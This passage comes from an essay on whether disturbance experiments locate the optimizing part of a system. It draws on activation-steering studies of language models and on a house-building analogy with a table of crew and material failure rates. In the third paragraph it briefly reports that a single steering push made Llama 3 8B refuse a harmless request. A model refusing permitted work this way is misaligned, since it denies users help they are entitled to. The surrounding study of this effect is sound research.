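Experiments that let the model keep writing after a disturbance come closer to testing for a target. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics while constantly pushing their internal activity toward an unrelated concept. One model, asked to explain probability, began writing about body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

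The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models did so in less than 1%. Without the push, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. The model returned to answering the question while the push continued, so answering the question is the nearest thing to a target in these experiments. But the model corrected fewer than one push in 25 by this measure, which misses any recovery the model doesn't announce.

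McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the part responsible by disabling 26 internal features associated with self-correction. This reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, so nearly three-quarters of them remained. Disabling random features did not reduce the rate. Part of the feedback loop runs through the text. When they gave the same model an off-topic opening without any push, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under the push.

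Other recoveries resemble a ball rolling back into a valley. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report that later layers draw artificial patterns of activity toward the patterns that ordinary text produces. They compare this to a pair of mechanical legs that can walk down a slope without any control. But a push can also move the activity into a different valley. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a push at a single position in the text was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The layers restore an ordinary pattern of activity, but that pattern may lead to a different answer from the original. The evidence comes mainly from the geometry of these patterns, and some of the experiments left out the surrounding text.

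Researchers can also disturb a model from outside by damaging its input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The models often still gave the correct next number, so many different inputs led to the same correct output. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, reaching 50% when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After further training on damaged sequences, it didn't fall to 50% until 90% of the numbers were damaged. Disabling half or even all of the eight attention heads in one layer made little difference to accuracy on average, so even damage to several parts of the model at once could be hard to detect.

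### Can a large enough disturbance settle it?

A defender of the criterion could reply that even with redundancy, a large enough disturbance, or enough disturbances at once, will always expose the optimizing part. Any crew stops building if all its workers are sick. But large disturbances also destroy the optimized part, so the test works only if some disturbances are large enough to stop the crew but small enough that the house can still be built.

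To see whether there is such a range, suppose the materials for the house come in ten crates, and a fire destroys some of the crates before work begins. The house needs 100 panels. Each crate holds 20 panels when supplies are ample and 12 when they are scarce. The table compares the fire with sickness among the ten workers who have paired up.

| Workers sick or crates burned | Crew (r_A) | Ample materials (r_B) | Scarce materials (r_B) |
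|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ample materials, the asymmetry appears at a disturbance size of two, is clearest at five, and disappears at six. With scarce materials, no disturbance size identifies the crew as the optimizing part. At size two, the criterion even identifies the materials instead, because the crew can cope with most cases of two members being sick but can't build a 100-panel house from 96 panels.

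If the investigator moved the crates instead of burning them, the crew would correct the disturbance however many were moved, and making enough workers sick would then identify the crew as the optimizing part. But this test compares displaced materials with disabled workers, and the same uneven comparison makes Flint's "2020s-era robot" look fragile next to its vase.

The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength, weak steering had little effect, and strong steering made the model repeat itself or write nonsense, so it could neither answer nor correct itself. Successful restarts were most common in a small range between the two. The right strength also differed between concepts. When they used the same strength for every concept, the success rate never exceeded 1.0%, compared with 3.8% when they adjusted it for each one.
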